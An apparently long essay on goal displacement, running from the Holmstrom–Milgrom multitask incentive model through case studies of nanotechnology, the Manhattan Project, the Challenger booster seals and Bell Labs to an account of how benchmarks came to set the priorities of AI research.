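Economists have worked out when rewarding a measure will do harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing to teach what the tests covered. The usual economic models included only one task, so they could not represent the opponents' worry.

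In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer cares about all of them but has noisy measures of only some, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with those measures. The worker will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide that time as the employer asks. Beyond that amount, effort becomes a burden, and an hour spent on one task makes an hour on any other more tiring.

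A researcher with two tasks shows what follows. The measured task is raising a score. The unmeasured one is checking whether the results hold outside the laboratory. The researcher willingly gives the project 10 hours a week and splits them evenly. The value of the work is the square root of the product of the two efforts:

value = √(5 × 5) = 5

The employer now offers a bonus worth 4 units for every hour that goes into the score. Suppose that the burden of working a little longer is zero at 10 hours and rises by one unit with each hour after that. The researcher then stops at 14 hours, where the burden equals the bonus. An hour of checking is just as tiring as an hour spent on the score and earns nothing, so all 14 hours go to the score:

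value = √(14 × 0) = 0

The employer pays more, gets 40 per cent more work, and ends up with nothing of value. The result is extreme because the work is worthless unless both tasks receive some effort. If value were the sum of the hours, the bonus would have raised it from 10 to 14.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition has the same structure. Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job with neither is worth nothing to the owner. They prove that the best contract of the kind they study contains no bonus for finishing on time. A bonus would draw all the builder's attention to speed, while a penalty for speed would draw it all away. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

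For cases in which the worker puts some effort into both tasks, they derive a formula for the best bonus rate on the measured one:

bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values added by a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure. In the researcher's case, an hour is equally tiring on either task, so C₁₂ equals C₂₂. With an even split, an extra hour also adds the same value on either task, so B₁ equals B₂. The numerator is then zero, so the best bonus is zero.

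The result is less severe if the researcher cares about the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without being paid extra for it. If the researcher keeps one hour for checking and gives 13 to the score, value is √(13 × 1), or about 3.6. With two hours of checking it is 4.9, and with three it is 5.7, which is more than the employer's original 5 before subtracting the cost of the bonus. The researcher will keep an hour for checking only if it is worth more to them than the 4 units it would otherwise earn, so a larger bonus leaves less time for checking. The calculation also assumes that the bonus doesn't weaken the researcher's concern for the work, which Austin warns outside rewards can do.

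Crowding out is also weaker when the tasks help each other. Suppose each of the first three hours of checking raises the score more than an hour of direct work would, because it uncovers faults that can then be repaired. A researcher who cares only about the bonus will then do three hours of checking, and value is again about 5.7. This happens because checking makes the measured work easier for the researcher. In the original example, the employer needed both tasks, but the researcher had no reason to do the unpaid one. In the formula, a negative C₁₂ means that effort on one task makes the other easier, and it raises the best bonus rate.

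Some evidence from firms fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on makers of electronic components, which used their own sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. Firms tended to use their own staff where an individual's sales were hard to measure, and this difficulty was the best predictor of their choice. The model predicts lower commissions for such employees. In fast-food chains, franchise holders kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit bonus. These patterns suggest that many firms avoid the problem by tying employees' pay only weakly to measured results, but they do not show how much harm firms suffer when they fail to avoid it.

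### Why managers keep a misleading measure

Nobody's aims change in the model. The researcher wants pay and rest throughout. An employer who understood the whole situation would withdraw the bonus, but real employers often see only that the score has gone up.

Austin offers two explanations of why flawed measures persist. In the "earnest" one, managers measure some of the things that matter and mistakenly believe they are measuring all of them. In the "cynical" one, managers know the measures are incomplete, but good figures also make them look good to their own superiors. An earnest manager who learns the truth should change the measure, as Blau's managers did, but a cynical manager has a reason to keep it. The next manager up may have the same reason, if that manager also reports the figure to someone.

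An organisation can have both kinds at once. It is most at risk of displacement when the people who could expose the gap between the measure and the aim would look worse if they did. An outsider can sometimes tell the two kinds apart by finding out who learned that the measure was misleading, when they learned it, and what they did next.

### The case for measuring

Doing without numbers is also dangerous. The hospital Perrow studied moved away from serving the poor while its official goals barely changed. A yearly count of poor patients might have alerted the trustees while they still had the power to object. When nothing is counted, the most influential people get to judge success, and anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny can claim that their work is too subtle to measure.

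Good measures can also improve results. Austin describes an experiment by Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", on men who loaded coal and iron ore. Taylor found that they moved more in a day if they lifted less than their maximum each time. The total weight loaded was a good measure because it covered nearly everything the employer wanted.

In 2000 the economist Edward Lazear reported that output per worker rose by 44 per cent at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, when it switched from hourly wages to payment for each windscreen installed. About half of the rise came from the same people doing more, and much of the rest from the company attracting and keeping faster workers. The new scheme could have encouraged careless work, but the company could trace a faulty windscreen to its installer, who had to replace it unpaid. Pay therefore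 depended on quality, the second task in Holmström and Milgrom's terms, as well as on quantity.

Hundreds of psychological studies have found that specific, challenging goals raise performance. Many of them measured performance on the same task the goal was set for, so they reveal little about the rest of the job. They do show that targets have strong effects, so a badly chosen target can do a lot of damage.

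Both sides therefore agree on a good deal, and disagree mostly about how often a measure covers enough of what matters or comes with a check on what it leaves out. Safelite's check worked because a badly fitted windscreen soon leaks and the customer comes back. A research organisation may wait years to learn whether a result was worth having, and until then the score may be the only evidence it can show a funder.

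## What happened to the aims of earlier research organisations

Research takes years, and the reason for starting it can weaken or disappear before the work is finished. This happened in four American cases, and the people involved responded differently. In nanotechnology, most people who joined the field had more modest aims than its founders. Scientists on the Manhattan Project learned that Germany was not building the atomic bomb they had feared. NASA promised more space shuttle flights than it could prepare for, and Bell Labs lost the monopoly that paid for its research.

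### Nanotechnology without the assemblers

Nanotechnology now covers most research on materials and devices between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Its first promoters had a narrower and far more ambitious goal. In 1977 Eric Drexler, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to think about molecular machines that could build other molecular machines. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) predicted that these machines, called assemblers, would make almost any product atom by atom and bring abundance, longer lives and colonies in space. It also warned that assemblers might copy themselves out of control and use up the Earth's resources. The goal of making products with assemblers became known as molecular manufacturing, and Drexler helped to found the Foresight Institute to promote it.

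Stine Grodal and Siobhan O'Mahony traced what became of this goal in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?* (2017), using interviews, observation and documents to follow five communities from 1986 to 2005. The communities were futurists such as Drexler, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs, and service providers such as investors and consultants.

Their model begins with futurists describing an ambitious goal in terms that appeal to many different groups. These groups adopt the language, and their support brings public attention and government money. The money attracts still more people, who have their own employers, customers and careers to consider. These separate interests hardly matter while supporting the goal only means talking about it. Once people have to decide what to work on, they choose projects that suit their own interests and can produce results soon, and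 those projects come to define the field. Grodal and O'Mahony concluded that the strategies that won support for molecular manufacturing also helped replace it with less ambitious goals. Hudson, in *Field mobilization and how little we know*, a blog post about the article, blames the short-term needs of funders and boosters.

*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) describes how futurists and officials first widened the field's definition and membership to gain money and prestige. The new resources led scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers to claim membership too, and the futurists and officials later tried to narrow the field again.

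*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) gives a similar account based on separate evidence, which comprises 16 interviews, 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. In the 1990s the futurists and the scientists still worked together. Drexler testified to Congress in 1992, and the chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize the following year, gave a keynote speech at the Foresight Institute's 1995 conference. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. By then scientists were defining nanotechnology by size, so a great deal of existing chemistry and physics qualified. In 2003 Smalley argued in a published debate with Drexler that assemblers could not work. No futurist appeared at the sampled congressional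 hearings after that year.

A law that Congress passed in 2003 shows how nanotechnology moved away from its original goal of molecular manufacturing. An earlier House bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a term that also covers processes chemists already used.

Many scientists dropped assemblers for the simpler reason that they did not believe in them. Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, quotes the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who called them "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". If Whitesides was right, the field corrected a mistake. But a writer for the Foresight Institute complains of a strong informal message in universities to exclude exactly the studies that would lead to molecular manufacturing. If so, scientists rejected the idea without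 testing it properly. In 2006 the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do, and recommended experiments.

Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) think that some of the growth in "nano" titles from the early 1990s almost certainly came from scientists relabelling existing research to attract funds. They also credit real advances that allowed new kinds of work at the nanoscale.

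The declared purpose of nanotechnology as a field changed, even though the futurists still wanted to build assemblers and chemists who had never believed in assemblers had no such goal to lose. A field has no charter and no directors who could announce a new aim. The futurists had sought a broad coalition as a means of building assemblers, and the coalition survived without them. The old vision remained useful to the coalition because, as Soft Machines' *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology* observes, people kept selling nanotechnology with grand promises. This is goal displacement across a field, so it is weaker evidence about what happens inside a single organisation.

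### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory from Britain, thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using his. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), the fear of a German bomb was already easing in 1943, as the German armies retreated, and many scientists began to worry about what would follow the war.

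Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalls a dinner in March 1944 with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Rotblat was shocked but stayed because, as he explained in an interview held by the National Security Archive, he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

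Few of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues probably knew why he left the Manhattan Project. Security officers had compiled a file that accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He refuted it, but they still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, and The New York Review of Books reports that they threatened him with arrest. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. The scientists who stayed therefore never had to answer his argument for leaving.

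From conversations before and after he left, Rotblat gathered several reasons why others did not follow him:

- Most often, they were curious to find out whether their calculations were right, and wanted to put off any debate about using the bomb until after the first test.
- Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

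Some scientists had qualms, but Rotblat thought that most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Ending the war with Japan was a new aim that a person could adopt openly and for good reasons. Staying out of curiosity or for a career fits goal displacement better, because the work itself, or the position it brought, had replaced the original aim. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, recalled in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981) that leaving after Germany's defeat had not occurred to him. This resembles Merton's description of officials who no longer ask what a rule is for.

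The government's aim had always been broader than Rotblat's. In May 1943 the project's military committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in 1947 that the objective throughout had been to be the first to produce an atomic weapon and use it. Stimson was defending the bombings, but the earlier records support him. The end of the German threat therefore removed only one of the government's reasons for the project. Some of the project's scientists had misunderstood what they were working for, or had joined for a reason the government only partly shared.

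Some of those who stayed remembered why they had come. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues in Chicago petitioned the president. They wrote that they had feared a German atomic attack, that this danger was over, and that the United States should not use the bomb on Japan without first publishing its surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Rotblat's account does not show how common goal displacement was at Los Alamos, because he published it some forty years after the events and did not count how many people gave each reason.

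### NASA's flight rate and the booster seals

NASA promised that the space shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical. Its administrator, James Beggs, told a Senate subcommittee in 1982 that safety, reliability and cost control were primary objectives. Frequent flights were a means to these ends because they would spread the programme's fixed costs and make each launch more routine.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986, reported that an early NASA plan had assumed a flight every week. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and was already short of staff and parts, but it was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. It had scheduled 15 for 1986.

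The accident began in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was made of steel segments, and two rubber rings sealed each joint. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the work, had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. The totals below come from the Commission's record of every flight and include the nozzle joints.

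| Year | Flights | Flights with heat, erosion or leaking gas at the booster seals |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2 | 1 |
| 1982 | 3 | 0 (one flight's boosters sank) |
| 1983 | 4 | 1 |
| 1984 | 5 | 3 |
| 1985 | 9 | 8 |

Engineers had known about a weakness in the joint since 1977, when a pressure test made it open slightly instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In December 1982 Marshall formally recognised that the second ring might not hold if the first failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers approved a waiver in March 1983. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol continued to list the joint as having a backup.

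When a flight in February 1984 came back with two damaged rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, and managers treated the 0.005-inch difference as a safety margin. That September Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, spoke of "allowable" erosion for the first time at a prelaunch review. In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into a nozzle ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, then damaged the backup ring. Mulloy placed a formal restriction on further launches, but waived it before each one.

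The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on archives and interviews, Vaughan describes how engineers and managers repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. After each safe return, the accepted damage became part of the standard for judging the next flight. Pressure to keep launching affected what they considered a good enough reason to stop. Senior officials saw only short summaries, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

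Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules. The reviews, the waivers and even the lifting of launch restrictions were official procedures. The Commission judged the managers more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, it found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to inform senior officials or act promptly. Vaughan and the Commission agree on much of what happened and differ mainly on whether the managers understood the danger.

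On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because the cold might stiffen the rings. Marshall's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The joints between segments were at about 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. All four earlier flights with joints below 66°F had shown signs of heat or damage at the joints, but only three of the many warmer flights had. Nobody presented the comparison in that form. On Vaughan's account, the decision could therefore have been an honest mistake, and the evidence about the seals does not by itself prove that the flight rate had replaced safety as an aim.

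Goal displacement is easier to see in how NASA used its staff and money. Challenger needed roughly 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles because managers had knowingly put off buying spares. This doubled the work and risked damaging both vehicles. The two crew simulators could support at most 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA held the final readiness review for Challenger while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found new seal damage on that mission's boosters.

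NASA needed spare parts, training and inspections to make shuttle flights routine, but the launch schedule used up the people and money needed to provide them. By pursuing a higher flight rate, managers undermined the routine operation it was meant to achieve. They had a partial defence, because Congress and paying customers expected launches, and cancelling flights would have raised the cost of each remaining one. The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the Challenger launch. NASA redesigned the booster joint and reorganised its management before flying the shuttle again in 1988.

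### Bell Labs before and after the break-up

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network as a regulated monopoly, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925 to serve that network. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947, partly because the network's vacuum tubes and mechanical switches were unreliable and used a lot of power. Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of information in 1948 while working there. Jon Gertner's history, *The Idea Factory* (2012), attributes much of this success to the laboratories' unusual position, which let researchers work for decades on problems AT&T would still have when they finished.

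Regulators allowed AT&T to recover the cost of research through telephone charges, so research funding was steady and did not depend on the latest product. AT&T had almost no rivals in its main business and expected to run the same network for generations, so it could profit from a discovery that took twenty years to become useful. Most of the staff at Bell Labs, its research arm, developed equipment to a timetable, but a smaller group of researchers had few deadlines. AT&T also had a political reason to be generous with its research, because useful science helped it argue that its monopoly served the public. Under a 1956 settlement with the Justice Department, it had to license its patents to other companies.

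In 1984 a second settlement separated the local telephone companies from AT&T, which kept Bell Labs but lost much of the secure income that had funded it. AT&T now had to compete in long-distance calls and equipment, and its managers increasingly asked researchers to help particular businesses. In 1996 AT&T put most of the laboratories into a new equipment company, Lucent, which ran into severe financial trouble after 2000. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined firm announced it was leaving basic research in materials physics and semiconductors.

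Long-term research at Bell Labs took more than a decade to fade. Steven Chu did prize-winning work there on cooling atoms with lasers in 1985, and in 1994 Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. The work survived for some time after the funding changed because the lab had established teams, a strong reputation and managers who valued basic science.

The retreat from basic science at AT&T and its successors was mission drift, but there is little sign that a means had replaced the end. AT&T had never promised to put science first, and had always treated it as a means to better telephone service and a secure monopoly. When the monopoly ended, the company had less use for discoveries that might take decades to pay off, and its successors said openly that they were cutting back. Physicists who had joined for the science lost a great deal.

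The Bell System had also distorted research before its breakup in 1984. In the 1930s a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, built a working answering machine, but AT&T shelved it, partly because it feared that customers would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* (Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, 2022) found that American telecommunications patenting rose after 1984, driven by companies outside the old system. This suggests that the arrangement that benefited Bell Labs was not always good for research elsewhere, but patents are a poor measure of fundamental science, so the finding does not settle whether the country gained overall.

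### Money, rivals, deadlines and clarity of aim

| Case | Funding | Rivalry | Deadlines | Clarity of aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Federal grants open to many kinds of research | Groups competed for grants and for the name | Yearly budgets, but no date for assemblers | Clear to futurists, vague in public |
| Manhattan Project | Ample government money | Germany at first, later the Soviet Union for some | The end of the war | Clear to each group, but not the same for all |
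| Space shuttle | Too little for the planned flights | Europe's Ariane rocket competed for satellites | Published launch dates | Safety, low cost and frequent flights could conflict |
| Bell Labs before 1984 | Steady income from telephone charges | Very little | Few for basic research | Broad but stable |
| Bell Labs after 1984 | Dependent on business results | Growing | Closer to product schedules | Shifted towards particular businesses |

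A shortage of money does not fully explain why these organisations lost their aims. The Manhattan Project had plenty, and many of its scientists still carried on after their reason for joining had gone. The terms of the funding seem to matter more. Federal officials funded nanotechnology under a definition that did not require work on molecular manufacturing, and NASA had promised more flights than its budget could support. Bell Labs had the most freedom when its income depended least on its next result.

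Competition shortened the time AT&T was willing to wait for a discovery. At Los Alamos, a rival gave people a reason to start, but the project had enough momentum to continue after that rival dropped out. An AI developer that justifies its speed by pointing to a competitor can expect people to ask what it would do if the competitor stopped.

Deadlines did the most damage at NASA, where preparing for each launch took time that engineers needed to understand the previous flight. Rotblat's aim was clear enough that he knew what would make his work on the Manhattan Project pointless, and he could recognise it when it happened. This did not stop the project, because the people in charge had other aims and he could not argue with his colleagues in public.

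Like the older cases from sociology, these four attracted attention because they were striking, so they cannot show how often research organisations lose their aims. Suppose 1,000 organisations work under heavy schedule pressure and 20 suffer a disaster. Someone who reads only about those 20 will find schedule pressure every time, although 98 per cent of the organisations avoided disaster. Hindsight also makes it easier for investigators to identify the warnings that mattered among the many that did not. To estimate how often organisations lose their aims, researchers would have to choose a group of organisations before knowing what became of them, record their stated aims, and follow the uneventful cases as carefully as the striking ones.

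## How benchmarks came to set the priorities of AI research

For its first thirty years, AI research had generous funders but no agreed way to tell whether it was succeeding. Researchers now judge most new methods by their scores on shared benchmarks. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the change to an experiment by American government officials in the 1980s. They interviewed 45 people, including academics who trained in the early research groups, officials who introduced the new tests, and researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They also read archives and searched 90,000 papers, published by 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, to count those on five kinds of AI method.

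One account of how benchmarks came to set the priorities of AI research distinguishes two ways of judging research. In organic evaluation, scientists in a field judge work slowly, through peer review, citation and their own attempts to use a result, weighing several qualities at once, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and whether the result explains anything. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or two qualities in advance and measures them in a standard way. A biologist who studies a bacterium out of curiosity can wait years for colleagues to decide what the work is worth, but a doctor who wants to treat an infection needs a clear result from a trial. Most sciences use both methods, but on this account AI research came to rely mainly on formal evaluation.

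### Thirty years without an agreed test

The researchers who founded AI research at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956 hoped to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, but they disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy looked for it in formal logic, Marvin Minsky in the interaction of many simple parts, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the rules of thumb people use to solve problems. Frank Rosenblatt built early neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells and learn by adjusting the strength of their internal connections. Experiments could not settle the disagreement because the computers of the time could handle only toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks.

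DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for much of this work and asked for little in return. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing programme in the early 1960s, believed in funding people rather than projects. Many programme managers could not assess the research themselves. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched speakers at meetings for signs of nervousness and other grant-holders for signs of boredom. Bold promises helped keep the money coming. Simon suggested in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

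By the early 1980s companies were investing heavily in expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules written by specialists. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive organs because nobody had entered the connection between that disease and the patient's sex. Buyers were disappointed, start-ups closed, and grants became harder to get.

### A contest with a score

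In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, had a small budget for speech recognition, a field with a poor reputation. John Pierce of Bell Labs had written in 1969 that it appealed to funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline. Sears proposed a competition in which each team would write a program to transcribe recordings it had never processed before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework, which consists of a dataset open to all competitors, a separate test set that the organisers hold back, and an automatic scoring rule.

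Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program that relied on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a statistical program that estimated which words were most likely to have produced a series of sounds. Some linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly in 1987 and clearly the following year, when five more teams took part. The score was crude because it ignored how much each word mattered to the meaning of a sentence, but the two contests settled a dispute that had lasted for years.

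DARPA's officials adopted the score as a means of getting useful programs. They also openly narrowed their funding, which had covered theories of intelligence, to progress on military and commercial tasks. Other branches of AI copied DARPA's contests, and achieving the best score to date gradually became almost a requirement for publishing at the main conferences.

Until about 2012, reviewers still cared about more than test scores. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological analysis as well as test results. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data looked good even if its final score was ordinary. Under Leslie Valiant's mathematical theory of learning, published in 1984, a program had to be probably approximately right without using unreasonable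 amounts of data or computing time. Several families of methods were popular in turn, partly because none could get far ahead on the computers of the day.

### How deep learning and benchmarks reinforced each other

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. With five guesses per test photograph, AlexNet missed the right label 15.3 per cent of the time and the runner-up 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network from 1989. The main difference was that it had 60 million adjustable numbers, while the older network had about 10,000. The team trained it on graphics chips made for video games.

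Researchers concluded that larger networks with more layers, trained on more data, would score higher. They call using many-layered networks "deep learning" and making them larger "scaling". Higher scores were easy to show to executives and attracted funding. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. The companies bought more chips and collected more data, and their scores rose again.

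The large networks were also hard to understand. There was often no mathematical argument for why a method worked, so reviewers relied more on benchmark scores. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a revised version of the history, calls the relationship between deep learning and benchmarks a symbiosis. Deep learning did best on the one quality that benchmarks measured, and its opacity made research harder to judge in any other way.

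Some researchers call the result a monoculture, a field in which one method and one standard of success crowd out the others. In their counts, papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number of papers on other families of methods stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing fast, the other methods' share of papers shrank.

The counts show when the change happened but not why. Researchers may have left the other methods because they worked less well. The interviews provide some evidence that predictability also mattered. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. That is a reason to prefer scaling even to a method that might turn out better. But large companies might have chosen scaling even without benchmarks, because bigger models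 improved their products. Benchmarks, cheap chips, huge datasets and company money arrived within a few years of each other, and with only one history to study, we cannot separate their effects.

### One researcher's choices

Suppose a doctoral student invents a way for a program to learn to recognise objects from few examples. The student's program correctly identifies 74 per cent of the objects in a standard test after training on 20,000 photographs. The leading program identifies 85 per cent but needs a million photographs. The student thinks the new method matters more, since few hospitals have a million labelled scans to train on.

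The student's funder has to choose among forty proposals on different subjects, and its officials want results they can compare, which the standard test provides. The conference reviewers, who have little time for each paper, also look for a score on that test, and they reject the student's paper. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reports that nearly every author in the field eventually receives complaints that a paper left out a certain dataset or that its method fell short of the best score on one.

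The following year the student downloads the leading program, changes one component and raises its score from 85 to 85.4 per cent. The paper is accepted, as are two more like it, and a university that counts publications at the main conferences offers the student a job. New students who join the former student's group start from the code that worked. Hundreds of people are now improving the leading program while nobody is improving the method for learning from few examples, so the gap between them widens each year. Anyone who later reviews the two has even better grounds for preferring the leader.

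Nobody in this story thinks that learning from few examples is worthless. The officials wanted a fair comparison, the reviewers wanted evidence, and the student wanted a career and may return to the old idea once they have a permanent post. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort has moved to the measured task, although no one's wishes have changed. But the field does less work on the neglected problem than most of its members might choose if they could decide together.

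### Measurements of the field up to 2020

Several studies have measured parts of this process. Most of their data predate the wide use of chatbots, so they describe the field's history better than its present state.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used a public catalogue of papers to examine how often researchers used each dataset in 133 areas of AI research. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area with five datasets would reach that figure if researchers had used them 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. After allowing for the size and age of each area, Koch, Denton and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

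Researchers also borrowed many of their tests from other tasks. In half of the areas, datasets created for a different task accounted for at least 57.8 per cent of dataset use. Only about 7 per cent of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use, so a few universities and companies strongly influenced what other researchers tried to improve.

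Language research was a partial exception. Concentration there rose more slowly, if at all, and half of the language areas borrowed less than 27.4 per cent of the time. Even so, in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) object to what they see as computational linguists' growing obsession with tables of scores.

Other data also show that researchers use a few datasets heavily. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular tenth of language datasets accounted for as many papers as all the rest combined.

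Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is healthy. Scientists can't compare results unless they share a test, and some datasets, such as recordings from self-driving cars, are too expensive for most groups to make. The figures also cannot show how much concentration would be too much.

When everyone uses the same few tests, the choice of tests can affect which methods rank highest. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark made up of eight tasks, using smaller sets of those tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and the order of the top three was almost never the same twice. The researchers call this a benchmark lottery, because a method can win partly by suiting the tasks that the community happened to adopt. They point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, an earlier version, involve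 comparing two or more pieces of text. This favours transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, which can relate every word in one passage to every word in another.

The same result can also be read more favourably, because all the winners came from a group of six models. The benchmark therefore separated strong models from weak ones whichever tasks it included, and was unreliable mainly for choosing among the best. That is still a serious fault in a field where a half-point gain can determine whether a paper is published.

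Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied how researchers justify their work. They chose 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19, and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers, the ability to generalise in 89 and efficiency in 84. Only four papers argued rigorously that their work was connected to a social need, and 68 mentioned no such need. Ninety-eight mentioned no possible harm. Over the decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent.

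A short technical paper need not explain its benefit to society, and a researcher who leaves this out may still have thought about it. The sample also consists of the papers that other researchers cited most, so it shows what the field admired rather than what its typical member believed. Even so, researchers who rarely discussed social benefit would probably have struggled to notice that rising scores were no longer bringing any. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) later applied a cruder word-based search to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in computer vision again stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. Those who study how people use computers were more likely to mention openness, so the pattern does not hold across all of computer science.

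### Work whose value appears later

A method with a low score may be a bad method, or it may depend on something that does not exist yet. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, describe the second case with the biological term "exaptation". In biology, exaptation occurs when a trait that evolved for one function becomes important for another, as bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. Similarly, engineers designed graphics chips for games, and the chips later made deep learning practical.

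An idea can find a new use only if somebody is still working on it or remembers it. The paper argues that fewer such ideas survive when a single standard determines what gets published and funded, and it calls this loss an exaptation tax. Its best example is machine translation. Researchers published neural approaches in 1997, but statistical systems that had been tuned for years dominated the benchmarks. Neural translation became competitive only around 2014, once computing power, data and training methods had caught up. The benchmarks eventually confirmed its worth, but most people didn't take it seriously until it matched the statistical systems on the benchmarks they already dominated.

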